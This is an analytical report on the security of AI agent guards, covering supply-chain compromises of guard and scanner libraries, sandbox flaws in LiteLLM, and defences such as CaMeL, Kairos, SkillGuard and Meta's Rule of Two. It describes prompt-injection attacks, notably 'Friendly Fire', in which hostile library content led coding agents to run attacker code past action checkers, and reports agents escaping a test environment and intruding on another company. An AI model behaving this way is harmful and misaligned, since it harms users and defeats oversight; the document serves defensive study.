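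This finding is only slightly reassuring, because the malware didn't need to send stolen data through the maintainers' systems. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes it as a worm that steals credentials and then spreads to every package it can access. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed the version to treat the computer as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. Their advisory doesn't estimate how many people had installed it.

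OSV attributes the release to TeamPCP, a criminal group, as part of a larger campaign. According to a security notice from LiteLLM (2026), a company that makes software for connecting to AI models, the campaign hit more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, so the attacker probably didn't choose this library because it was a guard. But guard libraries are still valuable targets, since they often run inside applications that hold access keys for AI models and cloud services.

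### From a scanner to a gateway

Two months earlier, the same group had compromised Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. The attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to reach LiteLLM's main product, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models from many providers. Trivy is a general security scanner and LiteLLM is a gateway, so neither is an agent guard. They are still fairly close analogies, because skill scanners also need to read a lot of files and some agent guards run inside gateways.

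Many projects run Trivy in a build pipeline, the series of automated steps that tests, scans and publishes their software. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains why this exposes so many secrets. A scanner has to read widely, and the settings and configuration files it reads often contain passwords and access keys. The pipeline also needs credentials to publish the finished software, and the scanner can read those too if every step runs in the same environment. A gateway accumulates secrets because it contacts each AI provider on behalf of many applications, so it holds the keys for all of them.

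According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used a configuration mistake in late February to steal a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked. The attackers used these on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy in pipelines, so pipelines set to use a familiar version received malicious code.

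Aqua says it contained the attack within about three hours, but its advice to users implies that the malicious component remained available for almost 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) lists the severity as 9.4.

Users had little chance of noticing the attack. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that Trivy's results still looked normal while the malware searched for credentials. The attackers also compromised a scanner from another company, Checkmarx, on 23 March.

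LiteLLM used Trivy in its own pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, write that the compromised scanner apparently gave attackers the company's publishing credentials. The two executives name three contributing causes:

- All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived publishing credentials.
- The pipeline did not restrict itself to a fixed version of Trivy.

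On 24 March, attackers used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM says these were available for about 40 minutes, Trend Micro says about three hours and Kaspersky says about five. Kaspersky may have counted until PyPI deleted the files, which happened after the quarantine, but this doesn't explain Trend Micro's figure.

The difference matters because, according to Trend Micro, people and automated systems downloaded LiteLLM 3.4 million times a day. At that rate, there would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 700,000 in five hours. Many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions, so neither figure estimates the number of victims.

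No security product found the malicious LiteLLM versions. A researcher noticed them because a bug in the malware made computers run out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the malware could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks before a release, according to its *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline still built, signed and published another malicious version, which stole credentials. Its valid signature showed only that it came from LiteLLM's pipeline, which attackers had compromised. LiteLLM says the attackers had to defeat several independent controls, so the new measures may have made the attack harder.

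### Comparison with antivirus updates

The faulty updates from McAfee and CrowdStrike were mistakes, but a malicious update could reach customers in the same way. The risk that someone will tamper with a security product before it reaches the customer is older than agent guards. Koret's 2014 survey found antivirus products that downloaded updates over unencrypted connections.

Open-source guards are also vulnerable to theft of their publishing credentials. Anyone who steals them can release a new version, which other software may install automatically. The researcher who found the malicious LiteLLM versions was testing a different tool that depended on LiteLLM.

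Users of a library can usually choose when to update, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could not delay the data file that crashed their machines in 2024. Users who waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious versions of guardrails-ai and LiteLLM. Waiting would not have protected everyone who used Trivy, because the attackers also changed the code that old version labels referred to. Those users needed to specify the exact code by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does.

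Waiting to install a new release delays fixes for real flaws, and it works only if somebody else installs the release early and notices a problem. But a guard library whose rules change once a month needs instant updates less than an antivirus product that must detect thousands of new malware samples a day. Aqua's paid product apparently escaped the Trivy attack partly because Aqua adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

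### Flaws in the guards' own code

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guards as short Python programs and test them with a tool that is supposed to run them in a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) reports that a program could escape the sandbox and run in the LiteLLM gateway itself. In LiteLLM's default container, the gateway runs as root, the Linux account with the most privileges.

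An attacker normally needs an administrator's credential to reach LiteLLM's guardrail tester. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 on one version of the standard scale and 7.5 on a newer version. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.11 by replacing its home-made sandbox, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601*. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes attempts to run code through the tester from eight internet addresses, at least one of which used a working exploit.

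Another flaw affected guards that administrators had saved for regular use. Averlon's *CVE-2026-59821* explains that, before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM did not apply the testing tool's sandbox to these guards. The first fix therefore seems to have given them a sandbox that had its own security flaw.

LiteLLM's advisory rates the severity of this second flaw at 2.1, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates it at 7.2. They used different versions of the scale, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Red Hat reasons that a successful attacker can run any code in the gateway. The low score makes more sense for a company that already trusts its gateway administrators with everything the gateway can access.

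A guard can also leak secrets without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that its record of a custom guard's response could include readable access keys. Administrators with access to the usage logs could see the keys, which could also spread to the company's monitoring systems. LiteLLM rated the problem high severity and has fixed it.

Guardrails AI has had security flaws apart from the malicious release. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists a code-injection flaw, affecting versions up to 0.6.7, in the program that installs additional checks from the project's online hub. Someone who published a malicious check could use the flaw to run code on the computers of people who installed that check. An older flaw, from 2024, let a malicious file run code when a user loaded it.

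None of these flaws lets an attacker take control just by sending text for the guard to classify. Symantec's engine flaws were worse in this respect, because an attacker only had to send a hostile file. One likely reason for the difference is that most guards read plain text, which takes much less code than unpacking hundreds of file formats. Guards that start opening archives, PDFs and images will face more of the problems that antivirus engines have.

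Fewer researchers may also have looked for flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired a security firm to audit its gateway and started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) then announced fixes for several more, including one critical flaw and two high-severity flaws that an attacker could exploit only with a valid access key for the gateway.

### Friendly Fire

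An attacker can manipulate a guard that uses a language model even if the guard's ordinary code has no flaws. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated this with an attack they called Friendly Fire. They asked coding agents to check an outside software library for security problems. The library contained hostile material, and the agents ran the attacker's program on the user's computer without asking for approval.

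The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code in Auto Mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex in Auto-review mode, with GPT-5.5. The attack got past the action checker in both modes. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes.

More recent models did not reliably do better. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed something inconsistent about the hostile program but ran it anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both answered no. But Claude Code had stopped a cruder attack, in which a library's maintainer planted an instruction to delete code.

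The demonstration has several limits. Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't give a success rate. They stopped once the program ran, so they did not show how much further an attacker could get. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known real attacks using the method and noted that users had to switch these modes on. Auto Mode has since become the default for many Claude Code users, so that last limit no longer applies to them, though they may now have newer models and an improved checker.

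The 720 attempts against Auto Mode all failed, but that test used fixed attacks. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote theirs for one particular task, so Friendly Fire does not contradict the test. The Hacker News reports that in a related attack, the security firm Tenet used a fake bug report to get coding agents to run its code in 85% of attempts. Those agents were fixing bugs rather than checking for threats, so the figure is not an estimate of Friendly Fire's success rate.

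AI Now informed Anthropic and OpenAI of the findings, which fell outside the companies' official programmes for reporting flaws, and offered to help verify them. Neither company had replied to ITPro's request for comment when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

An antivirus engine has no exact equivalent of this failure. Hostile files can cause it to give a wrong verdict, but it doesn't read a file's documentation and follow the advice. When it runs a suspicious program to observe its behavior, it uses an emulator. The closest parallels are "confusable deputy" flaws such as Defender's RedSun.

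### Should agents do critical defence?

The AI Now Institute draws a broad conclusion from Friendly Fire. It says agentic AI is "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains" and advises against using it for cyber defence or critical infrastructure. The argument has four main steps:

1. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the data they read from instructions, and a better model will not fix this.
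2. Defensive work requires an agent to read untrusted material, such as other people's code.
3. To do this work automatically, the agent also needs to run commands.
4. The available safeguards are inadequate. Action checkers make mistakes, attackers may escape from sandboxes, and people who have to approve every command stop paying attention.

The first two steps are well supported. Britain's NCSC takes a similar view of prompt injection, and an attack that works on four models from two companies is unlikely to depend on a flaw unique to one model. Still, results from four 2026 models can't prove that no future model will resist such attacks. Anthropic's study of professional testers also supports the point about human attention.

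The third step is the weakest. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the problem, but says it arises from a particular design. The agents in the demonstration could read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems in a single process. Much defensive work doesn't require that combination. An agent can look for vulnerabilities by reading code, and anyone who needs to run the code can do so on a separate machine that contains no secrets.

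AI Now's detailed recommendations partly allow for this. They advise against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, which follows closely from the demonstration. But they also advise against it if the agent's output will inform security decisions, which would rule out even an agent that only reads code and reports problems. Such an agent could miss an attack, as both models did when asked about prompt injections, but so can every other detector. It is worth using if it finds enough problems that people and ordinary scanners would miss, which Friendly Fire did not measure.

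Using AI for cyber defence may have considerable benefits. In the same month as AI Now's publication, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. This is one case, and detecting an intrusion doesn't require permission to run a stranger's code, but it is evidence against excluding AI from cyber defence altogether. The attack also weakens AI Now's argument that AI's value to attackers was too uncertain to justify the risks of using it for defence, because OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public.

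Friendly Fire therefore supports a narrower rule than AI Now's. An operator of critical systems should not let an agent review untrusted code while the agent has a shell (a program that runs commands) and access to anything important. This advice hardly depends on the missing success rate, because even a low rate would be dangerous. If 200 companies reviewed the same hostile library and the attack worked 2% of the time, about four of them would run the attacker's program.

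### Which privileges a guard needs

Many guards have more privileges than they need. The harm an attacker can do depends on these privileges and on whether the attacker has only deceived the guard or has taken control of its code.

| Kind of guard | What it needs | If an attacker deceives it | If an attacker controls its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model in an isolated process | The text to classify | A wrong label | Wrong labels on everything it checks |
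| Guard library inside an application | The text to classify | A wrong label | Access to whatever the application can reach |
| Action checker | Each proposed action, and the ability to block it | Approval of a harmful action | Approval of any action, and access to whatever its account can reach |
| Scanner in a build pipeline | The files to scan | A clean result for a malicious file | Access to any secrets in the same environment |
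| Gateway with guards | The traffic, and keys for the AI services | A harmful request or answer gets through | Access to the traffic and the keys |
| Reviewing agent with a shell | The code to review | The attacker's commands run with the agent's permissions | The same |

A guard that returns only a label exposes far less than an agent with a shell. A wrong label can still be serious when the agent it protects relies on it, but the guard gives the attacker no new permissions, and the protected agent would have been at least as exposed without it.

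However, this holds only if something outside the guard limits what it can do. The guardrails-ai library only needs to read text and return a result, but Python gives an imported library the same rights as the program that loads it. After an attacker replaced the library's code, the malicious version could therefore act with that program's privileges, as Safety's *PyPI* notes.

A developer can reduce this risk by running the guard in a separate process with no credentials, no internet access and no permission to change files. The application sends it text and receives a label. A malicious release could then give wrong answers or stop responding, but it could not easily steal the application's keys. This takes extra work to set up but should add little delay if both processes run on the same computer, since even a small guard model usually takes several milliseconds to classify a text.

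The same approach works for scanners. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code but did not need the credentials for publishing releases. After the March attack, LiteLLM said it would run its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments and replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. The October attack shows that the publishing step still needs protection, because some part of the pipeline has to be able to release software.

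Gateways and action checkers are harder to restrict. A gateway needs keys to contact AI services, although a company can limit each key's spending and permissions. An action checker must be able to block actions but doesn't need permission to carry them out. If it runs in the Windows kernel as part of a larger security product, as CrowdStrike's agent guard probably does, a flaw elsewhere in that product could expose the whole machine. A checker that only compares tool calls with a list of rules can run under an ordinary account with almost no access of its own.

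## Experiments on limiting what an agent can do

Some defences limit what an attack can achieve, so they don't need to recognise it. In a 2026 test on AgentDojo, the strictest of these stopped nearly every prompt injection, but also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half. Permissions for individual skills interfered less with the agent's tasks, but attacks still succeeded about half as often as before. A guard model seems to work best inside such limits, where its mistakes do less harm.

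### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. An agent that can't read a developer's access keys can't send them to anyone, even if a hostile bug report persuades it to try. This protection doesn't require a detector to judge the report, so it works even though perfect detection is impossible.

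There are several ways to apply the principle:

- With a list of approved programs, the operating system runs only what is on the list. New malware fails to run for the same reason as old malware.
- A sandbox gives a program access to few files and connections, so that a hijacked program can do little outside it.
- Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data prevents the text that an agent reads from choosing the agent's actions.

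All of these need software to enforce them. The standard description of what that software should be like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It introduced the reference monitor, which checks every access a program attempts. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lists Anderson's three requirements: the check must always run, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

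Most of the defences described so far fail at least one of these requirements. A security skill is only text, and hostile text can make the model ignore it. An action checker that inspects only tool calls is not always applied, because an agent can write and run a script. The checker then inspects the command that starts the script, but not the files the script opens. An antivirus engine that unpacks hundreds of file formats is far too large to verify.

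Anderson also rejected the idea of providing security as "an add-on to existing systems", and thought a system was unlikely to become secure unless its designers had planned for security. He was writing about computers shared by users with different security clearances, but the point applies fairly well to guard add-ons. He was equally sceptical of testing, and wrote that if a team of hired attackers failed to break in, the owner still didn't know whether the system was secure.

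### Evidence from ordinary computing

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that responds to break-ins on government networks, has ranked defences by how well they work. The table combines the rankings in the agency's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) with the ratings in its later list, *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*.

| Defence | Rank in 2014, out of 35 | Later rating | User resistance | Upfront cost |
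|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved programs | 1 | Essential | Medium | High |
| Updating applications | 2 | Essential | Low | High |
| Updating the operating system | 3 | Essential | Low | Medium |
| Restricting administrator privileges | 4 | Essential | Medium | High |
| Antivirus with heuristics and reputation checks | 22 | Very good | Low | Low |
| Antivirus that relies on signatures | 30 | Limited | Low | Low |

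According to the 2014 document, at least 85% of the intrusions the agency handled used unsophisticated techniques that the top four defences together would have stopped or limited. Updates also work without recognising the attack, because they remove the flaw it depends on, though they don't restrict a program.

This is expert judgement based on real cases, not an experiment. The agency also saw only the intrusions that got past existing defences, so its cases probably understate how useful antivirus software is. They are a better guide to what an organisation that already has antivirus software should add. The costs in the table help explain why many organisations start with antivirus software anyway.

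Experts and ordinary users disagree about these priorities. In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) asked 231 security experts and 294 other people for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Of the experts, 35% listed updates and 7% listed antivirus software, compared with 2% and 42% of the others.

Most of the experts still used antivirus software (63%, compared with 85% of the non-experts). Some said the need for it depended on the operating system, which the survey didn't ask about. Neither group was a random sample, because most of the experts came to the survey through a Google security blog and the non-experts were paid online workers in the United States. The survey also measured opinions rather than infections. Even so, a gap this large suggests that many people rely on the product that is easiest to install and neglect more effective measures.

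Some of the non-experts' reasons for avoiding updates were sensible. Ion and colleagues quote people who feared that updates would contain bugs, and an expert who worried that attackers could use automatic updates to deliver malicious code. Both have since happened to security products. CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file in 2024, and a malicious version of guardrails-ai was released in 2026.

Browsers are the best-known example of sandboxing. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) explained that Google's new browser, Chrome, gave few privileges to its rendering engine, the complicated part that interprets web pages. A separate process checked the engine's requests. They found that about 70% of the most serious flaws in recent browsers had been in the rendering engine, so the sandbox covered the part that most needed it. They accepted that counting flaws is a poor measure of security and that a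 sandbox doesn't stop phishing, in which the user gives a password to a fake site.

Sandboxing has worked reasonably well, but by a narrow margin. TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* describes a later Google analysis of 912 serious flaws. The article reports that sandboxing had kept Chrome's developers only just ahead of attackers, and that the developers were reaching the limits of what it could do.

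A list of approved programs works poorly for a coding agent, which constantly writes and runs new programs. A hijacked agent can also do a lot of damage with programs that any developer's list would include. It makes more sense to restrict which files and connections the agent can use, or how text can influence it.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is a Google DeepMind design that separates instructions from data (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step.

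Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a team's chat channel and email him the time of a meeting. This example adapts a plan from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026).

1. The planning model reads the user's request but never sees the channel. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address from the messages, and send the email to that address.
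2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with the people who are allowed to read them.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as coming from the channel.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter applies the operator's rules. A rule looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

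If an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to send out private files, the model that reads the message may be fooled, but it can't call tools, and its answer can only fill in an email address. The plan has no step that sends files, and nothing in the channel can add one.

A cleverer attacker posts a false address for Bob. The plan then runs as written, and the email goes to the attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking changes like this by design, but it does so only if the operator has written a suitable rule, such as one that accepts recipients only from the user's request or the company's address book.

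The same rule would block the email even if the channel contained Bob's real address, because labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The operator could have the interpreter prompt the user in such cases. Alternatively, the rule could apply only to emails with confidential contents, since the labels also record who may read a value. An email with a meeting time would then go through, but it might occasionally reach the wrong person.

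### What CaMeL's guarantee excludes

CaMeL guarantees that the agent's tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't create a new branch. If the interpreter works correctly, the guarantee holds no matter how attackers word their messages or how many times they try. None of the guard models tested against adaptive attackers offers a comparable guarantee.

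However, the guarantee covers only the agent's actions, not the truth of its reports. If a user asks for a summary of an email, hostile text in the email can still make the reading model write a false summary. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect someone who pastes hostile text into that request.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's rules check one tool call at a time, so an operator can't easily express a rule such as "the agent must resolve or escalate the incident ticket before it finishes". Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

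The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated this request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the planted text as trusted and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

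They solve this by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new channel. Protecting each agent separately looked almost perfect on this test, even though the researchers had already found an attack that defeated it, which shows that a benchmark can miss a serious weakness.

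### Security and completed tasks in AgentDojo

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL originally completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seems a modest price for a guarantee. But Hempel and colleagues got a much worse result when they ran several defences on the benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks |
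|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Progent restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that a language model writes for each task. Kairos, the researchers' own system, allows an action if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a source the operator trusts. It holds most other actions until a language model decides whether to allow them.

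The researchers enforced CaMeL's rules with no human to approve exceptions, so every blocked action stayed blocked. That probably explains much of the difference between 38% and 77%, though the agent's model also differed. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to work unattended. Hempel and colleagues had an interest in their own system's success and ran each configuration only once.

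Results for Progent also vary. In a revised evaluation using GPT-4o, its developers reported an attack success rate of 1.0%, about a tenth of the rate in the table. Since a model writes Progent's rules, a different model or set-up may produce worse ones.

Strict limits do worst when the agent can't know in advance what it will need to do. Hempel and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, but left out CaMeL because it fixes its plan before the task begins. Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent and 51.7% for Kairos. But during attacks Kairos completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was holding.

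The results above come from fixed attacks. When an attacker rewrote its text over six rounds, its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 8.8% with Kairos and 7.7% with Progent. This attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked. One that knew the defences' rules would probably do better, so these rates are not upper limits.

Human approval can recover some of the work that strict limits prevent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that strict limits lowered the task completion rate in AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points. The loss fell to 8.6 points when a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions. Real people might do worse because they get tired.

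### Why SkillGuard left so many attacks

SkillGuard applies permissions to skills, much as Android does to apps. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. When the agent attempts an action, SkillGuard checks whether the matching permission is on a loaded skill's list. It can then allow the action, block it or ask the user.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with 50 skills into which other researchers had inserted malicious instructions. In one version of each skill, the instruction was blunt, and in the other it looked like a normal part of the job. One document-editing skill contained an instruction to run a backup script that actually sent the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill had not declared that it needed to send data to the web.

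| Agent | Success of disguised attacks | Success of obvious attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

Gemini CLI accounts for 45 of the 58 attacks that still succeeded. All three agents ran on small or older models, so current models might resist more of the attacks on their own.

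The permissions were also too broad. One attack was an instruction to an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending, and the skill had legitimately declared those. Another was an instruction to the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document. A document editor has to be able to change words, so permissions of this kind would not stop the attack.

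Narrower permissions, such as letting the skill write only to addresses the user had named, would help with the emails but not with the document, where the harm is in the content. *Bounded Agents* found the same problem in 14 (78%) of the cases it analysed. In those 14, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user did.

Pan and colleagues also set the test to approve every request for a permission that the skill had declared. They regard their results as a minimum because a real user might refuse some requests. Asking users would help only if they paid attention, and most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

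The test was also easier than real use because the researchers wrote the permission lists themselves, from the safe version of each skill. In real use, someone who publishes a malicious skill would write its list and could declare everything the attack needs. A user or marketplace would then have to notice that the list allowed more than the skill needed for its stated purpose. SkillGuard also relies on a language model to work out what a script will do, so that part of its enforcement can make mistakes like any other guard model.

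### The Rule of Two

Designers can also avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, in any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that can read emails from anyone, access private data, and send emails to anyone. A hostile email could instruct it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant can read only emails from trusted senders, works in a test environment without private data, or can send emails only to trusted recipients. A person, or some other reliable check, should supervise any agent that needs all three abilities.

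The rule is easy to apply at the design stage and doesn't require predicting attacks. A coding agent that reads public bug reports, holds a developer's keys and can use the internet clearly breaks it, and the simplest fix would often be to take away the keys. But it is a rule of thumb that Meta supports with reasoning, not test results. Meta also accepts that some popular uses don't fit, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to ask, and that people may confirm warnings without reading them.

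Splitting a job between two sessions can seem to satisfy the rule without removing the danger. If one session reads the bug reports and passes a summary to another that holds the keys, the second session has still processed untrusted input. The three-agent system that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked failed in much the same way.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

A sandbox limits everything an agent does, including the actions of scripts it writes. Kairos protects a coding agent by running it inside a small virtual machine with its own operating system. Changes to the developer's files go into a temporary layer, and all web traffic passes through a proxy, a program that can inspect and hold requests. The agent doesn't have to be modified, so this also works for commercial products whose code is secret.

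Hempel and colleagues measured an extra delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request. They call this negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond, but it could be noticeable in large projects. If the delay per operation stayed the same, a build with 100,000 file operations would take about three minutes longer.

The attack success rates test Kairos's rules and its deciding model, not the virtual machine sandbox. AgentDojo's email accounts and files exist only in the benchmark's memory, so there was no real boundary to monitor, and the researchers connected Kairos to the simulated tool calls instead. The task may be harder in real use, where Kairos receives file operations and web requests without the names of the tools behind them.

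A sandbox alone can't detect misuse of the access it leaves the agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an attacker can have the agent put private data into a plausible message. Kairos has to allow all traffic to the model's provider, because the agent couldn't work without it.

The software that enforces limits can itself have flaws, as LiteLLM's sandbox for testing guards did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the company's test environment. Kairos's proxy also decrypts web traffic, which could weaken connections, as decryption by antivirus products did. Anderson's third requirement matters because a small monitor gives attackers less code to search for flaws.

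Many users don't have a sandbox. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw users have to switch on the sandbox themselves. OpenClaw's documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it significantly limits access to files and programs.

### What a guard model can add inside the limits

Fixed rules can't settle every case. Suppose a coding agent follows an online guide to set up a project, and the guide tells it to add a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. Many trustworthy guides include this step, but an attacker's guide could too. A monitor that has to decide immediately will either block legitimate work or let in a malicious script.

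Kairos can put off the decision by holding the new script in the temporary layer and letting the agent carry on as if the script were in place. If the script later tries to send out the developer's key, a rule blocks the attempt. A language model then looks at the whole sequence and decides whether to add the script to the developer's real files or discard it.

The model made the agent much more useful. When Kairos refused everything the rules couldn't settle, the agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks in runs without attacks. When the model decided those cases, the agent completed 85.1%, and the attack success rate did not rise by more than chance would explain. The rules released 83% of harmless actions without consulting the model, and the model wrongly refused only one of the rest.

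A guard model alone usually does much worse. *CT0* (2026) reports that one guard cut successful attacks in AgentDojo from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. The injection classifier had a similar effect in the tests by Hempel and colleagues. A classifier has to check all the text that the agent's tools return, whereas the model in Kairos checks only the doubtful actions and has a record of where each value came from. If the model rejects an action, Kairos tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task.

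The model can still be attacked because it has to read the untrusted text behind each doubtful action. The adaptive attacks that succeeded exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The model treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's.

However, the model can approve only what the rules leave open. Suppose a company's agent may pay known suppliers up to $100 without approval, and a guard model decides whether each payment makes sense. An attacker who fools the guard can cause a wrong payment of up to $100 but can't empty the account. The AgentDojo test didn't measure this benefit, because the researchers left out rules that forbid an action outright. They thought writing such rules with the benchmark's attacks in mind would make Kairos look better than it was.

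A guard model could also check for harm that permissions don't prevent, such as unwanted changes to a document's wording. It would need to compare the changes with the user's request, and it would make mistakes, but it wouldn't need permission to edit anything.

Using the model only for doubtful cases also saves money. Kairos increased the amount of text that models had to process by 17.7% in ordinary use and 33.6% during attacks, whereas CaMeL needs nearly three times as much as an ordinary agent. Kairos blocks the action if the deciding model fails or gives an unreadable answer. An attacker therefore cannot get an action approved by crashing the model, but an outage at the model's provider would block every doubtful action until the service returned.
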